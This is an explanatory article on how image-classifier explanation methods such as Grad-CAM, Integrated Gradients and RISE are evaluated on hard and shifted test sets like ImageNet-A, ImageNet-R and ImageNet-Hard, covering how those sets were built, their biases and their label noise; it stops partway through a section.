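# Testing image explanation methods on hard and shifted test sets

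## What image explanations claim, and why hard images test them

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stingray" or "volcano". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which perform long chains of arithmetic using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network learns these weights from labelled pictures. Nobody can read the reason for a particular label off the weights, so researchers have built explanation methods, which are procedures meant to identify what in the picture, the training data or the network led to a prediction. The best known produce heatmaps, which colour each part of a picture by how much it counted towards a label.

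Developers usually test image explanation methods on ordinary photographs that the classifier labels correctly. Fewer studies use hard images: photographs that fool the classifier, drawings of objects that appear mostly as photographs in its training data, or images selected based on the classifier's confidence.

### From a picture to probabilities

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, enters the network as three numbers per pixel, which makes more than 150,000 numbers, as Abhishek and Kamath (2022), in *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision*, point out. In a convolutional network, each layer slides small filters over the output of the layer before it and produces feature maps, grids of numbers that record where a learned pattern occurs. The last layers turn the final feature maps into one raw score per label. For a network trained on ImageNet, a collection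 of about 1.3 million photographs, that means 1,000 scores. A function called the softmax converts the scores $y$ into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{y_c}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}}$$

The predicted label is the one with the highest probability. The classifier's confidence in any label, including the true one, is the probability it assigns to that label.

In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) tested ResNeXt50-32x4d, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, on a photograph of a stingray. The photograph came from ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs that an earlier network had misclassified. ResNeXt50-32x4d gave "volcano" a probability of 0.878 and "stingray" 0.03, leaving about 0.09 for the other 998 labels. Calling this "a high-confidence image" would be ambiguous, because confidence was high in the predicted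 label but low in the true one. Because the softmax depends only on differences between scores, these probabilities also imply that the raw score for "volcano" was about 3.4 higher than the score for "stingray".

### What a heatmap claims

A heatmap scores each pixel or region by its importance to one label, called the target label, so changing the target label may change the map. Li and colleagues made two maps for a picture of a stingray that the classifier had labeled "volcano". The map for "volcano" highlighted the background around the animal, and the map for "stingray" highlighted the animal. Only the "volcano" map is a claim about why the classifier made its prediction, because the "stingray" map is meant to show where the picture supports a label the classifier did not choose.

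Li's team made both maps with Grad-CAM, the method of Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*. It works on the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, which still have a spatial layout. For a target label $c$, Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the raw score $y^c$ with respect to every cell of every feature map, that is, how much the score would change if that cell's value rose slightly. It averages these gradients over the $Z$ cells of each feature map to get one weight per map:

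$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

It then adds up the feature maps with those weights and sets negative values to zero, an operation called ReLU, so that only regions in favour of the label remain:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The result is coarse, 14 by 14 cells for the VGG-16 network, and software stretches it over the picture.

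Grad-CAM uses the raw class score, before the softmax, and this matters for hard images. Selvaraju and colleagues added imperceptible noise to a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell from 0.40 to about $10^{-20}$, yet the Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They counted this as robustness. It could also be seen as a weakness, because a viewer cannot tell from a map that highlights the dog at both probabilities whether the dog had any effect on the outcome. Similarly, the "stingray" map is not evidence that the classifier came close to the right answer.

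Integrated Gradients keeps track of the amount. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed it to repair a defect of plain gradients, which they illustrate with a function of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. It climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays flat after that. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient map gives $x$ no credit, although $x$ is responsible for the whole output. Their remedy is to pick a baseline input $x'$ that stands for absence, usually a black image, and to accumulate the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

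$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the toy case the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average gradient is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives $x$ a credit of 1. In general the credits sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. If the black image scores near zero, the pixel credits on the stingray photograph would sum to about 0.88 for "volcano" and 0.03 for "stingray". With a black baseline, a pixel that is already black gets zero credit, however much it affected the decision.

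Masking methods need no access to the network's interior. RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced, covers the picture $I$ with thousands of random masks $M_i$, feeds each masked copy to the classifier $f$ and records the target label's probability. A pixel $\lambda$ is important if the probability tends to be high when that pixel is visible:

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\,N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I\odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

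RISE makes its masks by enlarging small random grids and blurring their edges, so that the masks add no hard outlines to the picture. On a photograph of several sheep, one of them black, the map for "cow" highlighted the black sheep. The weakness of the approach is that a half-covered picture is unlike anything in the training data, so a change in probability may be caused by the covering itself.

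Other methods explain a prediction with similar training images. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) showed people the three training images nearest to the input, measured by the distance between feature maps in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-34. The search covered only the predicted class, so the stingray photograph would be shown with three volcanoes however little it resembled them. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) compares the input with neighbouring training points at every layer, and treats a lack of support among them as a reason to distrust the prediction. Both methods rely on similarity inside the network, and *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) warns that such a distance can mislead when it does not match human intuition. Similarity also does not establish that the neighbours caused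 the prediction. *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (2021) tested this by removing the neighbours from the training set, and found that predictions changed, though less often on handwritten digits than on small colour photographs. Viewers cannot confirm that an example is the nearest one unless they have the whole set to search, as *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) notes.

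### Faithful, plausible, useful

An explanation can be faithful, plausible or useful. Faithfulness is how closely it matches what the model used. Plausibility is how far it convinces people, which for a heatmap means how closely it matches what a person would point to. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished these two for language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, but the distinction applies equally to images. Usefulness is how much an explanation improves what a person can do. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) measured usefulness by having people study a classifier's predictions with explanations, then predict its labels on new images without explanations. The score is their accuracy divided by that of a group who studied without explanations, so a score of 1 means the explanations didn't help.

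Faithfulness is the hardest to measure. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, lists several tests that are not equivalent. One is to remove the top-ranked features and measure how much the prediction drops. Another is to check whether the credits add up to the total required by completeness, a test that Integrated Gradients passes by construction.

A map can look plausible and still be unfaithful to the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of a trained Inception v3 network with random numbers, layer by layer from the top. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly changed. Even with all the weights randomised, the method produced a neat outline of a bird, much like the output of an edge detector, which involves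 no classifier. Grad-CAM's maps did change. However, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passes when each picture contains several objects and only one determines the label. Passing is weak evidence too, since a map can depend on the weights and still mark the wrong place. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which ran the test on a newer kind of network, therefore goes too far in taking the changed maps as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees.

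A faithful map can also score poorly. Petsiuk and colleagues describe a car on a road, where the classifier may predict "car" partly because of the road. A map that marks the road would then be faithful but would lose points for marking areas outside the car.

In experiments by Colin and colleagues, a standard faithfulness score did not predict whether heatmaps would help people. Grad-CAM raised people's accuracy to 1.34 times the baseline on a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background. None of six heatmap methods helped on kit foxes and red foxes, with half the pictures misclassified by a ResNet-50. Colin and colleagues favor the explanation, restated in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), that a heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it is. People can use "the snow" as a rule, but "the ears" doesn't help when both animals have similar ears. Jacovi and Goldberg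 give a hypothetical example of an explanation that is useful but not faithful, a text heatmap that marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the model when punctuation is marked and would catch more errors, though every map misrepresents the model's reasoning.

Plausibility does not guarantee usefulness either. Nguyen and colleagues asked people to judge whether a classifier's label was correct, and gave some of them a map from a salient-object detector, a separate program that marks the most prominent object and ignores the classifier being explained. These maps are about as plausible as a map can be. On a set of ImageNet photographs where two thirds of the labels were wrong, half of those because of added noise, people who saw the maps scored 72.06%, compared with 72.44% for people who saw only the label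 and the classifier's confidence. On unaltered photographs weighted to match ImageNet's usual mix, heatmaps raised scores by up to about four points. Localisation scores, which rate a map by its overlap with a human-drawn box, correlated poorly with people's accuracy.

### Why a wrong answer is informative

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a clear photograph of a stingray under water, and the explanation map covers the animal. The predicted and true labels are the same, so there is only one label to explain and one map. A faithful method would produce this map if the classifier had used the animal, but the salient-object detector would produce it too. The classifier may instead have used the water, which is a useful clue because, as Li and colleagues observe, ImageNet's stingrays are mostly in water. In that case the map is wrong, but it would still get a high localisation score, while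 a correct map of the water would get a low one.

On the volcano photograph, a procedure that only finds the main object would mark the stingray for either target label. Grad-CAM marked the background for one label and the animal for the other, so it did more than find the object, at least on this picture. A tester with only correctly labelled photographs of lone, prominent animals could not have learned this.

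Another reason to test on hard images is that an explanation method might follow the model well on typical inputs and poorly on unusual ones. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that strict faithfulness is unattainable, because any explanation simplifies the model, and that researchers should instead measure how faithful an explanation is, possibly separately for different regions of the input space. If faithfulness does vary this way, a score from typical photographs does not apply to the unusual ones, where people most want an explanation.

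An error separates the two kinds of map only if the evidence for the wrong label lies away from the object. With the foxes, the evidence for both labels is on the same animal. Whether an image is hard also depends on the classifier. In 2021 the ResNet-50 scored zero on ImageNet-A, but Li and colleagues cite 83.7% for EfficientNet-L2, a much larger network also trained on a huge number of images from outside ImageNet. For a classifier that labels the stingray correctly, the target labels are the same again and the photograph loses this advantage.

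The serious difficulty is that the argument assumes someone can establish what the model used. In the stingray case, the evidence that the background caused the error is the Grad-CAM map, which cannot be used to prove its own accuracy. People may find the map convincing because it makes sense of the mistake. Selvaraju and colleagues report that seemingly unreasonable predictions have reasonable explanations, but "reasonable" is still a judgement of plausibility, now based on how well the map fits the error instead of the object. There is separate evidence for the set as a whole. When volunteers cropped ImageNet-A photographs to the object, the accuracy of the same ResNeXt50 rose from 4.81% to 29.42%. However, cropping also enlarges the object, and an average over thousands of pictures does not show what happened in one of them.

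In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues reported that no empirical test they could think of could distinguish between faults in the model, faults in the explanation method and side effects of altering the picture, so they turned to axioms. The problem remains even when the pictures are designed so that the right clues are known. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on artificial images with relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100% accuracy on its training images while ignoring the objects in the centre. The researchers therefore set the network's weights by hand, which makes it certain what the model uses but means studying a model that was not trained.

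## How the hard test sets are built

The stingray photograph is in ImageNet-A because two earlier networks failed to recognise the stingray. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues built the set for *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) by adversarial filtering, which means collecting natural images and keeping only those that a chosen classifier, the filter model, gets wrong. Other hard sets use drawings and sculptures instead of photographs, or ordinary photographs on which a classifier's confidence was misleading. These choices affect which classifiers fail on the images and what a tester can compare a heatmap with.

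### ImageNet-A, step by step

Hendrycks and colleagues first picked 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They wanted only errors that anyone would call bad, such as mistaking a Persian cat for a candle, and not forgivable ones, such as confusing a Norwich terrier with a Norfolk terrier. They left out rare classes ("snow leopard"), classes that had changed a lot since 2012 ("iPod") and classes that often appear in the background ("valley"). They then downloaded photographs of the 200 classes from Flickr, from the search engine DuckDuckGo and from iNaturalist, a website where users upload and label pictures of wildlife. They needed new photographs because ImageNet had too few test photographs of its own, and the filter would have left some classes with none.

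The filter consisted of two ResNet-50 networks trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. One then had extra training on the 200 classes, while the researchers used only the other's scores for those 200. Both networks classified ten crops of each photograph, taken from five positions and mirrored. The researchers deleted a photograph if the networks got any crop right, or if either network gave the true label a confidence above 15%.

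Some confusions, such as between Persian cats and lynxes, were far too common in the remaining photographs, so the team kept at most 15 photographs per confusion. Finally, graduate students who had memorised the class list picked clear photographs from the shortlist that showed only one of the classes. This took several months and produced 7,500 photographs.

For dragonflies, the team downloaded 81,413 photographs from iNaturalist. Filtering with the two networks left 8,925, or 11%. The cap on confusions reduced these to 1,452, from which the students picked 80, about one in a thousand of the photographs downloaded. Time limited the final selection, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that they could have selected hundreds more.

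If the cap lets each wrong label appear at most 15 times, the 1,452 dragonfly photographs must cover at least 97 different wrong labels. A wrong label that ResNet-50 gives to thousands of dragonflies therefore counts no more than one it gives to fifteen. Because the researchers evened out the mix of errors on purpose, the share of ImageNet-A photographs in which the background misled a classifier is a poor guide to how often backgrounds mislead it in ordinary use.

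Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students label about 90% of the photographs correctly, compared with 2.17% for a ResNet-50 that the team trained from scratch after building the set. Ordinary classifiers usually reach at least 90% on normal ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes.

After looking at tens of thousands of candidate photographs, the team described some recurring mistakes. Classifiers associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels, and wood with nails. Here the evidence for the wrong label lies away from the object, as it seemed to for the stingray. But the classifiers also mistook thin radiating lines for harvestman bugs and relied too much on colour and texture, where the misleading evidence may be on the object itself. The researchers gave no counts, so it is unclear from their description how much of ImageNet-A can distinguish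 a faithful heatmap from one that merely highlights the object.

### ImageNet-O, where no label is right

The same team also built ImageNet-O, a set of 2,000 images that belong to none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They started from ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes, and removed all images from those 1,000 classes. From the rest, they kept images that a ResNet-50 assigned to one of the 1,000 classes with high confidence, then selected clear ones by hand. One example is a Tyrannosaurus rex, which looks something like ImageNet's triceratops.

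ImageNet-O tests whether a classifier is less confident on images of unfamiliar things. Hendrycks and colleagues mixed its 2,000 images with ordinary ImageNet validation photographs of 200 classes and ranked them all by the classifier's confidence, lowest first. They used the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how well this ranking put the unfamiliar images first. A random ranking scores about 16.67%, the share of unfamiliar images in the mix. ResNet-50 did slightly worse, at 16.20%.

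An ImageNet-O picture has no true label among the classifier's outputs. A tester can make a heatmap for the predicted label but, unlike with the stingray, has no true-label heatmap to compare it with. The set also works only for classifiers trained only on the 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it becomes trivial for a model trained on ImageNet-22K, because that training data includes these images with their proper labels.

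### Renditions and sketches

ImageNet-R is hard because it shows objects as renditions (the "R" in its name), such as cartoons, sculptures, tattoos and toys, instead of in ordinary photographs. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021), a dissertation by one of the set's makers, describes 30,000 images from 200 ImageNet classes. Each image is labelled by the object it depicts, so a tattoo of a lion is labelled "lion". The set was designed to emphasise shape over texture, since a sculpture of a lion has a lion's outline but no fur.

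Basart compares accuracy on the renditions in ImageNet-R with accuracy on ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes. Explanation studies can use the same control, so that a method's lower score on renditions cannot be due to the choice of classes.

ImageNet-Sketch contains 50,889 black-and-white sketches covering all 1,000 classes, about 50 per class. The sketches have no colour and little texture. Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, found that some of the images were completely black, including one labelled "great white shark". They also found that each classifier recognised between 1.2% and 3% of the sketches only after zooming out. The standard preparation resizes a picture so that its shorter side is 256 pixels and then keeps only the central 224 by 224 pixels, so a heatmap can mark only what is inside that crop. In one example, the crop removes part of the animal.

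### Selection by confidence

Researchers can also make a hard set from ordinary photographs by using the classifier's confidence. Nguyen and colleagues did this for the study in which people saw a classifier's confidence while judging its labels. They took ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, removed the greyscale and very small ones, and ran a ResNet-34 on the remaining 48,203. They called a photograph hard if the network labelled it correctly with a confidence below 0.3, or wrongly with a confidence of 0.8 or more. Easy photographs were the reverse, labelled correctly with high confidence or wrongly with low confidence. Medium photographs had a confidence from 0.4 up to 0.6, whether the label was correct or wrong. They drew 50 correct and 50 wrong predictions for each difficulty level.

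"Hard" here means hard for the person, because the confidence shown on the screen misleads them about whether the classifier is right. ResNet-34 classified half of the hard photographs correctly. Photographs with a confidence between 0.3 and 0.4, or between 0.6 and 0.8, belong to no level. Each level has the same number of photographs, which is very different from the mix found in practice. In the same study, 70.93% of the dog photographs were classified correctly with high confidence.

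The word "low-confidence" is therefore risky without a label attached to it. The selection rules compare as follows.

| Images | Selecting model | Prediction | Confidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | two ResNet-50s | wrong | true label at 0.15 or less |
| ImageNet-O | ResNet-50 | wrong, as no label is right | predicted label high |
| Nguyen and colleagues, hard and correct | ResNet-34 | correct | predicted label, also the true one, below 0.3 |
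| Nguyen and colleagues, hard and wrong | ResNet-34 | wrong | predicted label at 0.8 or more |

If a network misclassifies a photograph with a confidence of 0.25 in its prediction and 0.05 in the true label, the photograph would meet ImageNet-A's confidence rule, but Nguyen and colleagues would call it easy. If the network had classified it correctly with a confidence of 0.25, they would call it hard, and ImageNet-A would exclude it.

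ImageNet-A's selection rule limits ResNet-50's confidence in the true label but sets no minimum for its confidence in the wrong one. Li and colleagues misstate this rule. They say the makers deleted a photograph if ResNet-50 labelled it correctly or misclassified it with low confidence, which would make every photograph in the set a confident mistake. One of their own examples is a garter snake that ResNeXt50 labelled "stone wall" with a confidence of only 0.322. ResNeXt50 was not used to filter the set, so the example does not refute their account, but it shows that their classifier's errors on the set were not all confident. Li and colleagues' mistake is understandable, because Hendrycks and colleagues write that they "select low-confidence images" and explain only in the next paragraph which confidence they mean.

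### How much is framing?

Taesiri's team wanted to know to what extent classifiers fail because the object is too small or off to one side. They resized each image to 36 scales, with the shorter side between 10 and 1,024 pixels. At each scale they cut out nine 224-by-224-pixel crops, centred on the cells of a three-by-three grid, which gave 324 versions of every image. They counted an image as solvable if the classifier labelled at least one version correctly.

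By this measure, ResNet-50 goes from 75.75% to 96.78% on ImageNet and from 0.21% to 66.68% on ImageNet-A. Even AlexNet, from 2012, reaches 90.03% on ImageNet. These figures are upper bounds that no one could reach in practice, because choosing the right crop requires knowing the right label.

They also need a baseline, since 324 attempts give a classifier many chances to be right by luck. Someone who names $K$ different labels out of $C$ without looking at the picture will include the true one with probability

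$$\min\left(1, \frac{K}{C}\right)$$

On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, guessing 324 different labels at random would include the right one 32.4% of the time. ResNet-50 scores far above this baseline, at 96.78%. ImageNet-A has only 200 classes, so 324 guesses are enough to name every label and the baseline is 100%. ResNet-50's 66.68% is below that, so it doesn't prove that framing is most of the problem. The baseline is generous because it assumes the guesser never repeats a label. With independent random guesses, it would be $1-(1-1/200)^{324}$, or about 80%, which is still higher than ResNet-50's score.

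A real classifier often gives the same wrong label to dozens of crops, so it can score below the baseline even if zooming helps. The best-of-324 figure therefore can't show whether zooming is useful on ImageNet-A. Taesiri and colleagues also report results for the 36 most useful crops, which are easier to interpret because the baseline falls to 18%, while ResNet-50 solves 55.68%. The ResNet-50 result is probably a little optimistic, because the team used the true labels to choose the crops.

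In the most convincing test, the team gave a classifier many zoomed-in crops of each image and took the label with the highest confidence in any crop, without using the true label. ResNet-50 then scored 16.11% on ImageNet-A. ViT-B/32, a network that processes an image as a sequence of square patches, rose from 9.64% to 24.69%. Zooming in helps, but much less than the upper bounds suggest.

The researchers also masked out the main object in ImageNet pictures and tested whether ViT-B/32 could label them from the background. It labelled 45.23% correctly at the best zoom and 13.38% with a single crop. The higher figure looks weaker because it counts the best of 168 attempts per picture, and guessing that many times would score at least 17%. The single-crop result is safer evidence that backgrounds alone can identify an object.

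### The centre bias

Some of the nine crop positions were more useful than others. ResNet-50's upper bound on ImageNet-A was about 25 points higher at the centre than at the worst position near the edge. The gap was about 23 points on ObjectNet, whose photographs crowd workers took while varying the background, rotation and viewpoint, and between about one and five points on the other sets. Taesiri and colleagues attribute the bias in ObjectNet to the long, narrow format of the smartphone pictures.

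The effect is strong enough to change an ImageNet-A score without any change to the classifier. When the team enlarged each photograph and cropped its centre, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0.09% to 14.58%. (Their main table gives 0.21% as the starting point, but either way it is close to zero.)

ImageNet-A's filter may be partly responsible. Its ten crops were presumably all at the usual scale, so a photograph could pass the filter even if ResNet-50 would have recognised a close-up of the middle. The zoom results fit this explanation, since ResNet-50 scored 2.43% on ImageNet-A when it took the most confident label over ten ordinary crops and 16.11% when it used zoomed-in crops.

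Centre zooming raised the accuracy of all the networks trained on ImageNet but lowered that of CLIP ViT-L/14. CLIP was trained on captioned pictures from the internet and classifies a picture by comparing it with a short text for each class. Taesiri and colleagues suggest that CLIP already does something like zooming internally and needs some background. This explanation is a guess, but the networks clearly behave differently, so the framing of an ImageNet-A photograph can make it hard for one network and not for another.

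### ImageNet-Hard and its labels

Taesiri's team then used the 324 crops to build a new set, keeping an image only if CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassified all 324 cropped versions. The candidates came from ImageNet, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet, ImageNet-V2 (a second ImageNet test set), and ImageNet-C (ImageNet pictures with artificial damage such as fog or noise). For ImageNet-C, the team reapplied the damage to the full pictures because the original version contains only the central part of each picture, which sometimes leaves out the main object.

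The filter left 13,925 images. The researchers removed 295 that made no sense, and the first author flagged 3,133 of the rest as ambiguous. Three students checked all the flagged images, and 38 others checked 50 each. A flagged image stayed if all three students accepted its label, or if two of them did and everyone in the larger group who saw it agreed. This removed another 2,280 images. The researchers then dropped 370 more from classes that are nearly impossible to tell apart, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", which left 10,980.

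The researchers estimate that 14.7% of the labels, or about 1,600 images, are still noise. Adversarial filtering tends to concentrate bad labels. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 photographs have a wrong label and that a good classifier fails on 5% of the others. The classifier will disagree with nearly all of the 10 wrong labels, so the filter keeps them along with about 50 real mistakes. This raises the share of wrong labels from 1% to about 17%. A better classifier makes fewer real mistakes, so wrong labels make up an even larger share of the images that the filter keeps.

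The mistakes of EfficientNet-L2, the best classifier the team tried on the set, point to the same difficulty. For each mistake, the researchers gave the true and predicted labels to the language model gpt-3.5-turbo, which rated 39.4% of the pairs as closely related, such as "bucket" and "barrel". Some of these errors may come from debatable labels, but the figure can't show how many because the language model was given only the labels, not the images.

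### Difficulty depends on the filter model

The accuracies that Taesiri and colleagues measured, with one standard crop per image, show how strongly a filter model affects a set.

| Classifier | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.16% | 1.75% | 21.10% | 10.05% | 7.34% |
| VGG-16 | 71.37% | 2.69% | 26.98% | 16.78% | 12.00% |
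| ResNet-18 | 69.45% | 1.37% | 32.14% | 19.41% | 10.86% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.75% | 0.21% | 35.39% | 22.91% | 14.74% |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.75% | 9.64% | 41.29% | 26.83% | 18.52% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.03% | 71.28% | 87.74% | 58.23% | 1.86% |

ResNet-50 scores almost 20 points higher than AlexNet on ImageNet but lower on ImageNet-A, where its 0.21% accuracy is below the 0.5% expected from random guessing among 200 labels. CLIP is the best classifier in the table on ImageNet-A but the worst on ImageNet-Hard, behind even AlexNet. ResNet-50's low score on ImageNet-A and CLIP's on ImageNet-Hard result from how those test sets were built, so they don't measure how good the networks are.

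ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch show no such reversal. On both, ResNet-50 scores higher than AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, and CLIP scores far higher than every other model. If the makers had used one of these networks as a filter model, its score should be lower than expected. This evidence is indirect, but for ImageNet-Sketch it agrees with Taesiri and colleagues, who class the set as one that relies on controlled collection rather than on images that models misclassify.

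The design of the network explains only part of the effect. Taesiri's team tested four ResNet-50s that differed only in their training, and their accuracies on ImageNet-A were 0.21%, 3.94%, 8.60% and 16.62%. OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 has the same design as the filter model for ImageNet-Hard but was trained on different data. It scored 15.60% on that set, while the filter model scored 1.86%. A study that reports results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A should therefore name the exact version of the network.

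These sets are hard for more than just the models used to filter them. Hendrycks and colleagues found that VGG-19 and DenseNet-121, which had no part in the filtering, scored 2.11% and 2.16% on ImageNet-A. Many networks of that period shared the weaknesses that make its photographs hard to classify.

An accuracy near zero makes it hard to compare an explanation method's heatmaps on correct and wrong predictions within the same set. ResNet-50, at 0.21% accuracy, gets about 16 of the 7,500 photographs right, which is too few for the comparison. A tester could take the correct predictions from ordinary ImageNet photographs, but these differ from ImageNet-A in many other ways. For example, Taesiri and colleagues ran an object-detection program on both sets and found that ImageNet-A pictures tend to contain more objects. If the heatmaps look worse on ImageNet-A, the cause could be the extra objects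 rather than the classifier's errors. Using a classifier of middling accuracy avoids this problem, because both groups can come from ImageNet-A. ViT-B/32 gets about 720 of the photographs right and 6,780 wrong.

### Which sets are still hard?

*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that ViT-B/16, a mid-sized CLIP network, had an accuracy of 47.87% on ImageNet-A, 73.98% on ImageNet-R and 46.08% on ImageNet-Sketch. The paper also tests more than 20 methods that adjust CLIP's predictions during testing, using only the unlabelled test images. The highest accuracies were 58.44% on ImageNet-A, 79.30% on ImageNet-R and 52.06% on ImageNet-Sketch, and no single method was best on all three.

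These scores are recent, but the larger CLIP ViT-L/14 had already done better on all three sets in 2023, as the table above shows. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R are no longer very hard for large networks trained on huge collections of pictures. CLIP even scores higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet itself. The comparison is a little unfair because ImageNet-R has only 200 classes, but renditions are clearly much less of an obstacle for CLIP than for ResNet-50. Taesiri and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's training pictures, which include many styles. If so, ImageNet-R is hardly a distribution shift for CLIP.

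ImageNet-Sketch has remained harder, at least for these CLIP networks. The highest score on ImageNet-Hard in 2023 was 39.00%, by EfficientNet-L2, which scores 88.40% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. All 68 OpenCLIP networks that Taesiri's team tested scored below 16%. Those results are three years old, and newer models may do much better. But because ImageNet-Hard has 14.7% label noise, a score close to 100% would be suspicious.

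Among networks trained on ImageNet alone, the best of the newer designs that Taesiri and colleagues tested, MaxViT-T, reached only 36.00% on ImageNet-A. Nguyen and colleagues chose a ResNet for their study partly because heatmap research had used ResNets so widely. ImageNet-A is still hard for the networks used in that research, but a result about a ResNet's heatmaps on it may not apply to a network that gets most of the same photographs right.

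### Boxes, centres and wrong targets

Localisation scores need a human-drawn box around the object, and many ImageNet photographs have one. Li and colleagues counted 110,664 ImageNet photographs with boxes in the 200 classes that ImageNet-A covers, but most have only one object marked even when several are visible. ImageNet-A came without object positions, so Li's team had to crop its photographs by hand.

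A bounding box marks the object named by the true label. A box around a stingray can show whether the "stingray" map highlights the animal, but if the model predicted "volcano", the box doesn't show where a faithful map for that prediction should fall. Nguyen and colleagues therefore computed their localisation scores only on correctly classified photographs. Hard sets consist largely of wrong predictions, so the usual score is unavailable for the maps that explain them.

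Where boxes exist, the centre bias can inflate localisation scores. On ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, a fixed blob in the centre of every image would probably overlap the object often, even though it does not depend on the classifier. Any localisation score on these sets should appear next to the blob's score, just as the best-of-324 figures should appear next to the guesser's.

Wrong labels harm explanation tests more than accuracy scores. Suppose a picture of a barrel is labelled "bucket" and the classifier answers "barrel". The test counts this as an error. A faithful heatmap would cover the barrel, and the tester might conclude that the method had failed to find the cause of the mistake. A heatmap for "bucket" would be no better, since the picture contains no bucket. About one in seven pictures in ImageNet-Hard is estimated to have a doubtful label, so testers who use this set should check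 the labels of their sampled pictures before judging any heatmaps.

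## Where heatmaps fall when the classifier is wrong

Researchers first used heatmaps on hard test sets to illustrate errors. Hendrycks and colleagues printed heatmaps beside several ImageNet-A failures to suggest why classifiers kept making certain mistakes, such as confusing metal with sundials.

Such a reading can easily go wrong. In one of their examples, an American alligator is swimming, and the predicted label jumps between unrelated classes from frame to frame. Classifiers labeled other pictures of the swimming alligator "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". If much the same water appears with a different label each time, the water alone doesn't explain why the classifier chose that label, even though a heatmap that marked the water could seem to explain any of them.

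### One hundred maps judged by eye

Li and colleagues used a random sample of 100 ImageNet-A photographs instead of hand-picked examples. They made Grad-CAM maps for the same ResNeXt50 that had mistaken the stingray for a volcano. The network got only 6 of the 100 right. For about 70% of the 94 errors, the team judged by eye that the map for the predicted label did not overlap the object at all. In one photograph, the network labelled a lynx "park bench" with a confidence of 0.728, and the map highlighted the wooden bridge under the animal. The team concluded that backgrounds had misled the network.

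With 94 errors, the 70% carries a sampling error of about nine points either way. The bigger problem is that nobody knows how often a meaningless map would miss the object. Suppose the object and the highlighted region are both squares a quarter as wide as the picture, each placed at random. They overlap horizontally with probability 5/9, and vertically with the same probability, so they miss each other in

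$$1 - \left(\tfrac{5}{9}\right)^2 \approx 69\%$$

of pictures. If the highlighted square is half as wide as the picture, the figure falls to 31%.

Objects of this size are common in ImageNet-A. Li and colleagues found that the object's longer side spans a quarter of the picture or less in 41% of the photographs. Neither 69% nor 31% is a proper baseline, because ImageNet-A's objects are usually near the centre and Grad-CAM's highlighted regions vary in size and shape. Li's team could have measured the baseline by pairing each map with the object position from a different photograph. Without that comparison, the 70% is only weak evidence that the maps reflect anything in the network.

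### Taking the background away

Li's team also tested this explanation by reducing the amount of background the classifier uses. If the background causes the errors, this should reduce them. The team used object detectors, which draw boxes around objects and label each box. They trained one, Faster R-CNN, on ImageNet photographs with human-drawn boxes, then turned it into a classifier by using the label of its most confident box as the prediction. In one photograph, the detector labeled an ant with a confidence of 0.13 and a breastplate and a bison with 0.06 each, so the prediction was "ant".

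The detectors worked on 800 by 600 pixel images, so the team also retrained the plain classifiers at that size for a fair comparison. In their cropping experiment, the classifiers saw only the contents of a box that one of ten volunteers had drawn around the object. The table gives the accuracies on ImageNet-A.

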